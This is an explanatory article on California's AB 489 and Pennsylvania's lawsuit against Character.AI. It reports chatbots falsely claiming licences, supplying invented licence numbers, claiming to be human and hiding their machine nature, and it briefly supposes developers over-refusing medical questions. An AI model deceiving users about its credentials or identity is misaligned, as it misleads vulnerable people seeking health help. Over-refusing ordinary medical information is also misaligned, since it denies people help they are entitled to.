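# California's AB 489: the ban on AI systems that pose as licensed health professionals

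## Therapist chatbots and the law on professional titles before AB 489

AB 489, a California law, applies the state's rules on professional health titles, such as "physician" and "psychologist", to anyone who develops or deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the care or advice. The bill became chapter 615 of the state's 2025 statutes on 11 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 489* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

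Legislators wrote the older title rules with people in mind, such as unlicensed healers and practitioners who claimed credentials they hadn't earned. By 2025 chatbots were producing the same claims, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whom a licensing board could pursue for them.

### Licences, practice acts and titles

In California, each licensed health profession has its own statute, called a practice act, and a licensing board that disciplines licence holders and acts against people who work without a licence. The Medical Board of California does this for physicians and the Board of Psychology for psychologists. These boards are part of the state's Department of Consumer Affairs.

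A practice act usually allows only licence holders to do certain work and use the professional titles associated with it. Lawyers call the restriction on titles "title protection". According to the Assembly Business and Professions Committee's analysis of AB 489 (2025), the legislature restricted only the title for a few occupations. For example, nobody needs a licence to do an athletic trainer's job, but only people who have met certain requirements may use the title. Misusing a title is typically a misdemeanour, and many licensing boards can also issue citations and fines.

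Section 2052 of California's *Business and Professions Code* bans the unlicensed practice of medicine. It covers anyone who diagnoses, treats or prescribes for a physical or mental condition without a valid certificate. Anyone who commits the offence, or aids or abets it, faces a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both.

Section 2054, as reproduced by FindLaw, makes it a misdemeanour for someone without a physician's certificate to put "doctor", "physician", "Dr.", "M.D." or similar terms on a sign, business card, letterhead or advertisement, or to pose as a physician in any other way. The section has exceptions. For example, a historian with a doctorate may go by "Dr.", because nobody would take the title as an offer of medical care.

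Someone who treats infections without a licence, but uses only his own name and makes no claims about his training, is practising unlicensed without claiming a title. The California Attorney General considered the opposite case in an older opinion on acupuncturists. They were entitled to practise acupuncture, but the Attorney General concluded that a certain title or its initials, standing alone in an advertisement, would wrongly suggest a physician's licence. Further information that removed this suggestion could make the advertisement proper. The offences of unlicensed practice and misleading use of a title overlap, since section 2052 also covers people who merely advertise that they treat the sick. For psychology, a single sentence in section 2903 of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code* bars anyone without a licence from practising psychology or from representing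 "himself or herself" to be a psychologist.

A company cannot solve the problem by applying for a licence, because section 2400 of California's *Business and Professions Code* gives corporations and other artificial legal entities no professional rights, privileges or powers. According to the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Actions re Unlicensed Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2011), sections 2400 and 2052 together ban unlicensed practice by companies as well as lay people, with limited exceptions.

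On paper, a chatbot company could neither practise medicine nor hold the credential its product might claim. It was less clear whether a board could enforce the title rules against the company. The Business and Professions Committee reported that it was uncertain whether those rules applied to AI programs, or to the people who build and offer them. It also conceded that existing law could be read as already forbidding the conduct, either as unlicensed practice or as an unfair business practice. Medical Board of California staff went further, writing in the board's *Legislative Analysis* of the bill that the Medical Practice Act already prohibited the conduct and that the board could act on it.

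The staff confined that view to medicine, though, and the chatbots that worried legislators most were posing as therapists. The committee's list of reserved titles includes "physical therapist", "occupational therapist", "marriage and family therapist" and "inhalation therapist", but not "therapist" on its own. Under section 2902 of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code*, however, people who use "psychotherapist" in a title represent themselves as psychologists. A character named "Therapist" may therefore break no title rule by its name alone, but a legal problem arises if it also says it is licensed or lists credentials.

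### Two disclosure laws that missed the problem

California had already legislated twice on machines that might pass for people. Neither law dealt with false credentials.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force from July 2019, made it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The law applies only if whoever uses the bot intends to mislead, and does so to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to promote a commercial sale or influence a vote. A conversation about depression ordinarily does neither, though a paid therapy app is arguably selling something. Clear and conspicuous disclosure that the bot is a bot also removes liability altogether, so a chatbot could carry a prominent "AI" label and claim a psychology licence in its first message without violating SB 1001.

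AB 3030, passed in 2024, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The text in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024) requires a disclaimer that AI generated the message, along with instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must stay visible throughout an online chat, and patients must hear it at the start and end of a phone call. If a licensed human has read and reviewed the message, it doesn't need the disclaimer. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

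AB 3030 applies only to clinics, so it does not cover a company that offers AI characters for entertainment, however medical the conversation becomes. Even in a clinic, the law requires a label but does not restrict which titles the software may use.

### Chatbots with licence numbers

Anyone could go online and find chatbots claiming to be licensed. Character.AI, for example, lets people talk to characters that other users have set up. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, cites one called "Therapist". When staff looked it up on 12 April 2025, it opened conversations by saying it was a licensed and certified counsellor trained in cognitive behavioural therapy.

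The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint that 21 other groups joined, gives a fuller version of the greeting. It presents the character as a "Licensed Clinical Professional Counselor" who had worked in therapy since 1999. Character.AI's own counter showed 46 million interactions, but that figure doesn't show how many people were involved or how many of them believed the greeting.

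The user who creates a character writes its name, a short description and a greeting, and the company's language model generates the replies. A company could therefore say that an anonymous user invented the false licence in the greeting. But the groups behind the complaint created a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and specified in its description that it was unlicensed. When they asked for its licence numbers, the model still generated a reply claiming a North Carolina licence, number 5255.

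This is the most useful item in the complaint, because the claim came from the company's model and contradicted what the creator had written. But it is only one conversation, and the tester asked a leading question, having told the bot how glad they were to see that it was a licensed therapist. Language models often produce answers that agree with what a user seems to believe. The exchange is good evidence that the model would falsely claim a licence when a user assumed there was one, as a distressed person might well do. It doesn't show how often the model would do so unprompted.

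The groups got similar results on Meta's AI Studio, a comparable service. When they asked a therapy character there about its licences, it gave details for Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and then for 33 other jurisdictions. It also offered a "secure link" for verification, but the linked page did not exist. The complaint reprints an exchange in which another Meta character gave a journalist from the news site 404 Media a psychologist's licence number and advice on how to check it.

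These are direct observations by advocates who wanted regulators to act and chose examples that supported their case. The coalition filed its complaint with state attorneys general, licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission on 12 June 2025, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025). By then the Assembly had already passed the bill. Several of the groups relied on the complaint again in the Consumer Federation of America's *A.B 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an October letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

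False claims of medical expertise also appeared outside chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, quoted a *Rolling Stone* article on videos in which lifelike AI avatars posed as medical experts to sell unproven products on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok. This evidence is a secondhand press report, and the committee did not say how many videos there were or how many people bought the products. Existing law also covered these videos better than it covered free chatbots, because California already prohibits misleading statements made to sell goods.

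### The small disclaimer, and the question of harm

In a letter that the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted, the California Psychological Association described a small line at the bottom of Character.AI's screen warning users that the chatbot was AI, not a real person, and that they should treat what it said as fiction. The association considered this warning inadequate and called the product false advertising.

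In the company's favour, the disclaimer was accurate, and the acupuncture opinion had accepted that extra information can correct a misleading title. But the acupuncturist's extra words would explain the title, whereas the chatbot's replies kept contradicting the disclaimer beneath them. When asked for its licence number, "Therapist" answered that professional ethics forbade sharing it. When asked about privacy, it promised confidentiality except where the law required disclosure, though the Consumer Federation of America points out that Character.AI's privacy policy let the company use chats for purposes such as product development and marketing. The committee thought that young, elderly or emotionally vulnerable users might be misled despite the disclaimer. That is plausible, but the committee cited no measurement of how many users read the disclaimer or believed it.

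The association had also asked licensed psychologists among its members to test a similar bot. They reported that it failed to respond appropriately to suicidality, and to threats of violence in response to bullying. Because the testers were qualified to judge, their report is better evidence than an anecdote, but it falls well short of a study. The quoted letter does not give the number of conversations, a script or a failure rate, and the association's members have a professional interest in the result. The consumer groups' complaint cites similar findings from May 2025 by Moore and colleagues at Stanford, who found that language models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to some common and critical conditions. Both findings concern the quality of the replies, which could be equally bad from a chatbot that did not claim a licence.

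Legislators' evidence of serious harm came from two lawsuits against Character.AI, and their own staff disagreed about what the suits involved. The Business and Professions Committee, relying on newspaper reports, wrote that a Florida teenager who died by suicide and a Texas teenager who became violent towards his parents had each been talking to a chatbot that claimed to be a psychologist. Three weeks later, the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the cases did not involve bots impersonating medical professionals. *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis for the Assembly's final vote, returned to the first account. Both accounts described allegations in pending cases, which are weak evidence that a false title, rather than the conversation as a whole, caused the harm.

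Attorney General Rob Bonta had meanwhile set out the state's reading of the law in an advisory of 13 January 2025, which AGORA archives as *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Law to AI in Healthcare* (2025). He took the position that only humans can hold a licence to practise medicine in California and that nobody may delegate the practice of medicine to AI. Using AI to override a clinician's judgement about what a patient needs might also break the ban on corporate medicine and the Unfair Competition Law. The advisory is a legal opinion from the official who would bring the cases. It does not bind a court, and it is not evidence of how chatbots behave. The passages that legislators quoted concern treatment decisions and do not address chatbots using professional titles. They also support the Medical Board staff's argument that much of the necessary law already existed.

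### What therapy chatbots can do for people

The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also reported evidence that therapy chatbots can help. Researchers at Dartmouth College had tested a chatbot called Therabot in an experiment with 210 people. In the group that used it, symptoms of depression fell by 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31% and concerns about body image by 19%.

The committee, which took the figures from a report in *MIT Technology Review*, noted that participants had reported their own symptoms and that the sample was fairly small. The percentages also describe the change within the treated group. People who enter a trial while unwell often improve somewhat without treatment, so the chatbot's effect is the difference between the treated group and the comparison group. The committee's summary leaves out that difference. The result is encouraging and is much stronger evidence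 of benefit than a counter showing millions of interactions, but it does not show that people would benefit from a character that a stranger set up on an entertainment platform by filling in a few boxes.

The committee also accepted that chatbots such as Wysa and Woebot could help patients between sessions with a human therapist, or make help easier to reach. These potential benefits would be a serious objection to a law that stopped software from offering mental health support, but they are a much weaker objection to a ban on false credentials, unless the false credential is part of what makes people willing to confide. Nothing in the committee's account of the Therabot trial suggests that the benefit depended on a false credential.

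## The passage and wording of AB 489, February to October 2025

Assemblymember Mia Bonta, an Oakland Democrat who chaired the Assembly Health Committee, introduced AB 489 on 10 February 2025. In her office's press release that day, *Assemblymember Mia Bonta Introduces Legislation* (2025), she said that Californians deserved "truth, honesty, and transparency in their healthcare". Some later accounts wrongly credit the bill to Rob Bonta, the Attorney General, who supported it but did not write it. One is the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's note *California's AB 489 Signed into Law* (2025), which names "Assemblymember Rob Bonta".

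In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are usually outside groups that propose or promote it. AB 489's two sponsors were the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and SEIU California, the state council of a service workers' union whose members include nurses.

The roll calls in LegiScan's *CA AB489* (2025) show that the Assembly passed the bill 79–0 on 2 June and the Senate passed it 39–0 on 4 September. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes on 8 September, again by 79–0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 11 October. All nine legislators who sponsored it were Democrats, but nobody from either party voted against it in committee or on the floor.

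### Why nobody opposed it

No organisation registered opposition, and the supporters included groups that normally disagree about AI in health care. The California Nurses Association and Hippocratic AI, which makes AI agents for health care, both backed the bill. In a fact sheet on a later bill, National Nurses United, the national union linked to the California association, cited Hippocratic AI as an example of a developer that markets its products as cheaper substitutes for licensed clinicians. Kaiser Permanente, which runs hospitals and sells health insurance, and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce also supported AB 489. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral.

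The professions had a clear interest in the bill. A reserved title is worth less if software can use it freely, and patients who have been fooled once may trust the real holders less. Monique Hernandez, a nurse and SEIU officer whom Assemblymember Mia Bonta's office quoted in September, said that passing chatbots off as licensed professionals undermined the trust nurses build at the bedside. The president of the California Psychological Association said the bill would protect consumers and "the expertise of health care professionals". In licensing disputes, protecting patients often conflicts with protecting an occupation, but here both aims supported the same rule.

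The committee analyses list Kaiser and the chamber of commerce as supporters but don't give their reasons. The most likely reason is that the bill required very little of them. It did not require safety testing, a new disclaimer or a licence for medical software, and hospitals could still use AI for notes, triage and advice. A company that already described its product honestly had nothing to change, and it stood to gain if competitors had to stop making misleading claims. The bill also seemed likely to cost the state little. The Assembly Appropriations Committee reported in May that the licensing boards had received few complaints about AI and did not expect a significant increase overall, though several expected more work.

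The votes are good evidence that legislators agreed on the narrow issue of false credentials, but almost no evidence of how much clinical work they would let software do.

### What changed between drafts

The text of AB 489 settled early. The version introduced already applied to whoever "develops or deploys" a system and contained both bans that are now law. At that stage, the ban on implying that a licensed human was at work covered only "care or advice".

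The California Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses family therapists, clinical social workers and counsellors. Its *Bill Analysis* (2025) of that version, prepared for an April meeting, explained that the board could act against an individual for unlicensed practice but not against a business. Staff could not tell whether the bill would change that and were working with Bonta's office on an answer.

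Bonta amended the bill on 10 April. The text attached to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2025) for May has four additions:

- a definition of generative AI, alongside the existing definition of AI
- the words "reports, or assessments" after "care" and "advice"
- an express power for boards to seek an injunction, which is a court order to stop
- a clause preserving any other remedy a board already had.

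The May analysis no longer carries the comment about unclear authority, so the injunction power was probably the answer to the staff's question.

The committee analyses don't explain why Bonta added "reports, or assessments", but the words fairly clearly cover documents that software can produce without talking to the patient, such as a scan report or a psychological assessment. A company could have argued that such documents were neither care nor advice. The definition of generative AI matters less, because the definition of AI already included any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

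The Senate made only trivial changes to the bill, inserting a missing space after "AI" in June and deleting some redundant words from a cross-reference in July. The California Legislature's analysis for the final vote called the Senate amendments "minor and technical", but it still described the bill using the old wording, "care or advice", which leaves out the April expansion.

### Subdivision (b): old title rules, new defendants

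The final text, in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), adds two sections to the Business and Professions Code. Section 4999.8 contains the definitions, and Section 4999.9 contains the rules about conduct, in subdivisions (b) and (c), and the enforcement provisions, in (a) and (d).

Subdivision (b) relies on existing restrictions on wording rather than adding its own list of forbidden words. Wherever the code's division on the "healing arts" bars people from using specified terms, letters or phrases to suggest a licence they don't hold, subdivision (b) makes that rule enforceable against a person or company whose AI system uses them. For example, the Board of Psychology would start with the rule that reserves "psychologist", check whether the system used that word, and identify who built or offered the system. The American Psychological Association had argued for this approach in a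 December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission. In reasoning quoted by the Assembly Business and Professions Committee, the association said that licensing exists to protect consumers, so the prohibitions on unqualified people should also apply to chatbots.

AB 489 defines a "health care profession" as any profession licensed or regulated under the healing arts division, plus those governed by initiative acts, which are laws that voters passed directly. The committee lists about thirty reserved titles, including "veterinarian", "acupuncturist", "certified massage therapist" and "perfusionist" (someone who operates a heart-lung machine during surgery). The law therefore covers a pet-advice bot that claims to be a licensed veterinarian.

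The ban applies only where the reserved words appear in the system's "advertising or functionality". Advertising plainly includes app store descriptions and web pages. The statute doesn't define functionality, but the word has to include what a chatbot writes to its users, because legislators were responding to chatbots that claimed licences in conversation. It is less certain that a system is "using" a title in its functionality when a user coaxes a single false sentence out of a general-purpose model. The wording could cover that case, and it doesn't require a pattern of conduct.

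Unlike SB 1001, the 2018 bot law, subdivision (b) has no intent requirement and no exemption for systems that carry a disclaimer. A developer can't defeat a claim under AB 489 merely by showing that it never meant to deceive anyone or that the screen displayed an "AI" label, although the label may affect what a reader takes the words to imply.

### Subdivision (c): the implied human

Subdivision (c) prohibits any term, letter or phrase that indicates or implies that a "natural person" (a human) with the appropriate licence is providing the care, advice, report or assessment. The words need not be a reserved title. "One of our clinicians is reading your message now" would break this rule if only software were reading it.

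Falsely claiming to be human does not by itself violate subdivision (c). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a test by the magazine *WIRED* of a phone bot from a company called Bland AI. In a mock call from a dermatology office, the bot agreed to hide from the patient that she was talking to a machine. This was deceptive, but a caller from a doctor's office could easily be a receptionist, who needs no licence. Subdivision (c) would apply only if the bot's words implied that a doctor or nurse was giving advice.

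The drafting has two gaps. The more surprising is that subdivision (c) does not contain the word "falsely" or any equivalent. Read literally, it would prohibit a telehealth company from stating that a licensed doctor is giving the advice on its AI-assisted platform, even when that is true. Law firms have assumed an exception for real professional involvement, and a court would very likely find one, because the bill's title refers to "deceptive terms or letters". But the text does not include this exception or indicate how much involvement would be enough. Having a doctor approve every reply would clearly be enough, but a doctor who helped to design the system two years ago is probably not "providing" the advice.

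The bill also leaves some doubt about who is responsible. Subdivision (b) names developers and deployers, but subdivision (c) provides only that the use of such wording "is prohibited". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) described the bill as making developers and deployers answerable for violations by their systems, which is the natural reading of the two subdivisions together. Someone could still argue that (c) extends to other people, such as a user who writes a character.

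### The wording applied to six cases

A bot that says it is a licensed counsellor clearly breaks the law. "Professional clinical counselor" is a reserved title, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences notes that the law also forbids unlicensed people from advertising themselves as licensees. If the bot also claims to be human, it breaks subdivision (c) too. The Alameda Post's *Bill Introduced to Prevent AI Systems from Impersonating Health Care Providers* reproduced a chat in which a character called "Psychologist C.AI" answered a user's question with "Yes, I am a real person." This would have been a clear violation had the law been in force.

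Subdivision (c) doesn't apply to an "AI doctor" that says it is not human, because nobody is implying that a human is involved. The better reading is that subdivision (b) does cover it, though this isn't certain. A company would argue that everyone knows software can't hold a medical licence, so "AI doctor" doesn't imply one. But that argument would excuse every chatbot that admitted to being a chatbot, and (b) would then prohibit little that (c) doesn't already prohibit. Oakland Privacy, one of the bill's supporters, told legislators that software should not be able to present itself as "an AI Doctor or Robot MD". The privacy committee quoted this, but it is an advocate's view and not the legislature's. "Robot MD" is the stronger case for applying (b) because it uses a physician's letters, though it isn't certain either.

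**A "nurse advice" chat run by AI** was Bonta's own example. She said consumers should be able to trust that a licensed human nurse staffs such a line or chat box. "Nurse" is a reserved title, and "nurse advice" without further explanation implies that a nurse is giving it, so both subdivisions apply. Whether they apply is less clear if software handles the opening questions and a nurse then takes over. The name would be accurate for part of the service, and the safest course for the company would be to tell the patient when the nurse takes over.

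AB 489 does not prohibit a general chatbot from giving a diagnosis if it claims no title. The diagnosis might amount to unlicensed practice under section 2052, but that is a separate offence with its own difficulties. If the chatbot adds something like "I see this a lot in my patients", it falls under subdivision (c), because the phrase implies that a practising clinician is speaking, even though it contains no reserved title.

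Suppose a user of an entertainment platform names a character "Dr. Reyes, licensed psychologist". The platform still develops or deploys the system in which the title appears, and subdivision (b) does not depend on who typed the words. The platform could argue that the user supplied the claim, and it might invoke section 230, the federal law that limits websites' liability for what their users post. Both arguments are weaker where the company's own model invents the credential, as Character.AI's did for the "Trauma therapist". AB 489 does not define "developer" or "deployer", so it is unclear whether the user also counts as one.

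A surgeon who talks to other characters in a short story the user asked for is not offering the reader care, so subdivision (c) doesn't apply, and in context the title doesn't suggest that the software holds a licence. Role-play is more difficult. A user might ask a chatbot to act as a psychiatrist and then describe their own depression. They know this is a pretence, but the advice they receive is about their real life. The statute has no exception for fiction or for a user's consent. A board would have to argue that the words still implied a licence to someone who had requested the performance. That argument seems weak at the start of a conversation and stronger after weeks of it, particularly if the bot denies being a machine.

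### Icons, tone and design

Several law firms have told clients that AB 489 covers more than wording. Epstein Becker Green, writing before Newsom signed the bill, advised companies to remove icons, terminology and phrasing that imply licensed care, and suggested that even "conversational tone" could be a problem. *AI in Healthcare Faces New Guardrails Under California's AB 489*, which Bruton, Fruth and colleagues wrote after the signing, lists icons and "other design elements" among the things the law prohibits. The two notes shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because both warn about the same three marketing phrases, "doctor-level", "clinician-guided" and "expert-backed", in the same order.

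Other firms followed the statute more closely. Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025) describes a ban on terms that imply licensure or certification, and Hooper, Lundy & Bookman refer to titles, post-nominal letters and phrases.

The narrower reading fits the text better. Both subdivisions cover "terms, letters, or phrases" or a "term, letter, or phrase", which would not include an image such as a picture of a stethoscope. The legislature could have used broader language from Section 651 of the same code, which bars licensed practitioners from making a false or misleading "statement, claim, or image". The Assembly Business and Professions Committee cited that section in its analysis of AB 489. In June the Senate's business and professions committee also discussed how AI systems can use human-like gestures, facial expressions and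 imitated emotion to mislead people, and linked these techniques to chatbots that pose as health professionals. A court could take that discussion as evidence of a broad purpose. But the legislature made only one later amendment, a July change to a cross-reference, and left design out of the text.

Tone is an even weaker basis than icons for saying a chatbot implies it has a licence. A chatbot that asks how long the pain has lasted and whether it gets worse at night sounds like a doctor because those are sensible questions. If that tone alone implied a licence, almost any competent health chatbot would be illegal, and Kaiser and Hippocratic AI probably would not have supported the bill.

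Design can still matter as context. The phrase "your care team is here" is ambiguous on a plain screen, but much less so beside a photograph of a woman in a white coat. The phrase would then be the violation, and the photograph would help prove what the phrase implied. The firms' advice is a reasonable precaution, since a misleading photograph is easy to remove, but the advice is not settled law.

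The statute covers phrases, so it could apply to "clinician-guided", "doctor-level" and "expert-backed" in marketing. "Clinician-guided" is the riskiest because it suggests that a licensed person takes part in the care. "Doctor-level" uses a reserved word, but it compares the product's quality with a doctor's rather than claiming a licence. "Expert-backed" names no profession. Ordinary false advertising law looks like a more natural way to challenge the last two.

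### Is the law too broad or too vague?

The earliest criticism of the bill was that it was vague. Nixon Peabody wrote in a client alert on 20 February 2025 that several of the bill's terms would need clarification, and questioned whether the licensing agencies had the capacity to monitor compliance. PYMNTS's *California Bill Targets Misleading AI Used in Healthcare* repeated the point about capacity. The April amendments strengthened the boards' powers but did not define "develops", "deploys", "functionality" or "implies".

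The criticism is fair in borderline cases, such as the "AI doctor" and the role-played psychiatrist, but much weaker in the clear cases at which the law is mainly aimed. A company doesn't need a definition of "functionality" to know that its chatbot shouldn't claim to be a licensed psychologist, and boards have long applied words like "imply" to signs and business cards. Unlike a business card, whose wording is chosen once, a language model produces new wording in every conversation, so its developer can reduce false claims but can't guarantee that none will occur.

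This leads to the worry that the law will deter useful products. Epstein Becker Green warned of redesigned interfaces and riskier marketing, and said health AI companies must comply while sustaining the pace of innovation. A cautious developer might go further than the law requires and have its model refuse to answer medical questions or play a doctor in any story. Neither Epstein Becker Green nor Bruton and colleagues cite a product withdrawn or weakened because of AB 489, so this worry is a prediction based on incentives.

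The statute gives companies little reason to refuse medical questions, because it doesn't restrict medical information, and a chatbot can explain a blood test without any title. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta cited University of Michigan findings that 76% of adults over 50 considered health information from their providers very trustworthy, while only 1% said the same of AI-generated health information. An honest label could therefore put some people off a tool that would have helped them. But the same difference in trust makes a false title so effective, and 92% of the age group wanted to know whether information came from a person or from AI. Letting companies use a doctor's credibility to overcome distrust of AI would take the decision about whether to trust it away from people who said they wanted to make it.

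The more serious risk is that the law will discourage true statements. If doctors do review a company's chatbot's answers, that is useful for users to know. But subdivision (c) omits the word "falsely", which gives the company's lawyers a reason to delete the statement. Adding the word would remove most of this risk, and every clear violation described above would still be a violation.

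## Enforcement by licensing boards and courts since January 2026

AB 489 created no new agency or fine. It relies on the health licensing boards, whose usual sanction is to take away a licence. That doesn't work against a company that never had one, so a board that wants to stop a chatbot will usually have to go to court. No California board appears to have announced a case under AB 489 in the law's first eleven months, but boards generally keep complaints and investigations confidential until they file a case, so some may be under way. The most informative case comes from Pennsylvania, whose medical board sued the company behind Character.AI in May 2026 under a much older statute.

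### From a complaint to a court order

Section 4999.9(a) gives jurisdiction to the "appropriate" board, which depends on the profession the AI claims. A user would complain to the Board of Psychology about a companion app character that claims to be a licensed psychologist, and to the Board of Behavioral Sciences about one that claims to be a family therapist. If a character claims both professions in one conversation, either board could presumably take up the complaint, and the statute has no rule for choosing between them.

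AB 489 doesn't prescribe an investigation procedure. An investigator would probably want to repeat the conversation from a California account, because a language model may answer differently the next time and a single screenshot is easy to dispute. The investigator would also have to identify which company built the system and which one offers it to the public, since the law covers both.

The board could then use section 125.5 of the Business and Professions Code. As the Medical Board of California summarises it, the section lets a board ask a superior court, the state's trial court, for an injunction against anyone who has violated the law the board administers or is about to. The board needs approval from the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs, but it needn't wait for the chatbot to deceive another user.

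AB 489 refers to section 125.5 by number. Without that reference, a company could have argued that no board "administers" the new rules, because they are in a chapter of their own, outside every profession's practice act.

An injunction stops future conduct but does not compensate anyone. It may also be hard to write. An order to delete one character would achieve little on a platform where users can make another in a few minutes. If the order instead barred all characters from ever claiming a health licence, a judge would have to decide how many false claims generated by a language model amount to a violation.

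### What a violation costs

The board keeps its other existing remedies, and the penalties depend on which part of AB 489 the company broke. According to the legislative digest printed with the final text, the law expands "the scope of existing crimes". That fits subdivision (b), which extends the old title rules to AI companies. If a chatbot misuses "physician", its developer or deployer may have committed the misdemeanour in section 2054, and a local prosecutor could bring charges. For other titles, the penalty depends on that profession's practice act. The fine of up to $10,000 in section 2052 is for unlicensed practice, which a prosecutor would have to prove separately.

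Subdivision (c) bars AI systems from implying that a licensed human is at work. It does not rely on an existing offence, so an injunction is the only specific remedy the new chapter provides for violations.

A company could owe more under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Only the Attorney General and certain local government lawyers can seek that penalty, so a licensing board would have to persuade one of them to bring the case.

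Section 4999.9(d) makes "each use" of a prohibited term a separate violation, so the maximum penalty can grow quickly. If a chatbot character introduces itself as "Dr. Lane, M.D.", then writes "I'm a licensed physician" and later "speaking as your physician", the conversation contains three violations, counting "M.D." once and "physician" twice and ignoring "Dr.". If 1,000 users have the same conversation, there are 3,000 violations, and at $2,500 each the maximum penalty is $7.5 million.

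A judge might not accept that figure, because subdivision (d) counts violations "of this chapter" and the Unfair Competition Law is a different statute. Counting one violation per user would give a maximum of $2.5 million, and the judge could impose much less than the maximum under either count. Counting each use also gives a strange result if the app displays "M.D." above every message, since each message could then be a separate violation. The method of counting doesn't affect an injunction, for which a single use could be enough.

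### The Medical Board's preparations

In December 2025 the Medical Board of California listed three tasks to implement the law. By January 2026, it would report the new law in its newsletter and work with the Department of Consumer Affairs on an enforcement code for tracking complaints about AI. It would also publish another newsletter article during the year. Staff expected the code to involve only minor, one-time costs.

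These plans were administrative, but the separate complaint code could be useful because it would let the state count complaints about chatbots posing as clinicians. Legislators had little idea how often Californians made such complaints when they passed AB 489.

Staff at the Medical Board of California did not expect AB 489 to expand the board's authority, because they thought the Medical Practice Act already covered the conduct. In May 2025 they recommended that the board support the bill anyway, partly because it would help any other board whose practice act lacked the same power.

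If the Medical Board's staff were right, the law mainly helps boards such as the Board of Behavioral Sciences, whose staff had doubted that board's power over businesses. But the Medical Board's staff were judging their own agency's powers, and a chatbot company would certainly dispute their view. Pennsylvania's lawsuit puts much the same view before a court.

### Pennsylvania and "Emilie"

Pennsylvania had no law on AI in health care when it sued, according to *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), a note from the law firm Troutman. It relied instead on its Medical Practice Act. Earlier in the year, the state had set up a 12-member task force to look for chatbots engaged in unlicensed practice, along with a form, hotline and email address for complaints. When the Shapiro Administration announced the suit, it called the case the task force's first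 enforcement action.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account with his government email address and searched for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and he chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By 17 April 2026 the character had about 45,500 user interactions.

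The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself to see if medication might help, and it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It then claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a licence there too, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia, and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence.

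This conversation is better evidence than most of what California's legislators had in 2025, because a public official recorded it for use in court and the doctor character was already on the platform. He did ask leading questions, and one conversation can't show how often the character claimed a licence to other people. But Pennsylvania isn't trying to prove how often that happened, and its statute lets a court stop unlicensed practice without evidence that it injured any particular person.

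Pennsylvania says that Character Technologies, which runs the platform, is itself practising medicine unlawfully by letting a character, "Emilie", present itself as a licensed doctor. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks the bar for proving this looks low. Pennsylvania's ban covers both practising medicine and merely claiming to be authorised to do so, for example by using a title. On that reading, the state need not show that "Emilie" gave anyone medical care.

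Pennsylvania still has to attribute the character's words to the company. A user wrote the character, a model generated the replies, and no employee claimed to be a psychiatrist. AB 489 would make this step much easier in California, because subdivision (b) makes the title rules enforceable against whoever develops or deploys the system. A win for Pennsylvania would support the Medical Board staff's view that older statutes were enough, but it would not bind California courts. If Pennsylvania lost on this point, AB 489 would look more valuable.

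The state is seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues, and a cease-and-desist order, but not damages. According to Epstein Becker Green's blog Health Law Advisor, the order sought in the complaint would cover chatbots that include any characters purporting to be health professionals, not just "Emilie". The order needs to be that broad to work because users have created more than eighteen million characters on the platform.

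### Fiction and disclaimers as a defence

Character Technologies' known defence comes from statements to the press, in which it said that its characters "are fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. According to the law firm Dechert (2026), part of the argument is that users who have been told an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

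The reliance argument would be a serious defense against a user who sued for damages, but it is weak against Pennsylvania, which doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the character or was harmed. AB 489 doesn't mention reliance either.

The company's stronger argument is that the character is fictional. The description "You are her patient" reads like the opening of a role-play, and someone who accepts that part may understand that the psychiatrist is invented. But the investigator found the character by searching for a medical specialty, described ordinary symptoms of depression, and asked about a licence in the state where he was. Nothing in the replies signalled that the licence was part of the story. Troutman concluded that regulators may look past standard warnings to what the user experiences, particularly when the system affirms that it has a licence. Cooley adds that a company's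 disclaimers can be used to show that it knew the law.

Both firms advise technology and health companies, and their notes are predictions. There appears to be no published ruling on Pennsylvania's request. Neither their notes nor Dechert's analysis discusses a free-speech defence or section 230, although a platform whose users write the characters has an obvious reason to invoke section 230.

### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

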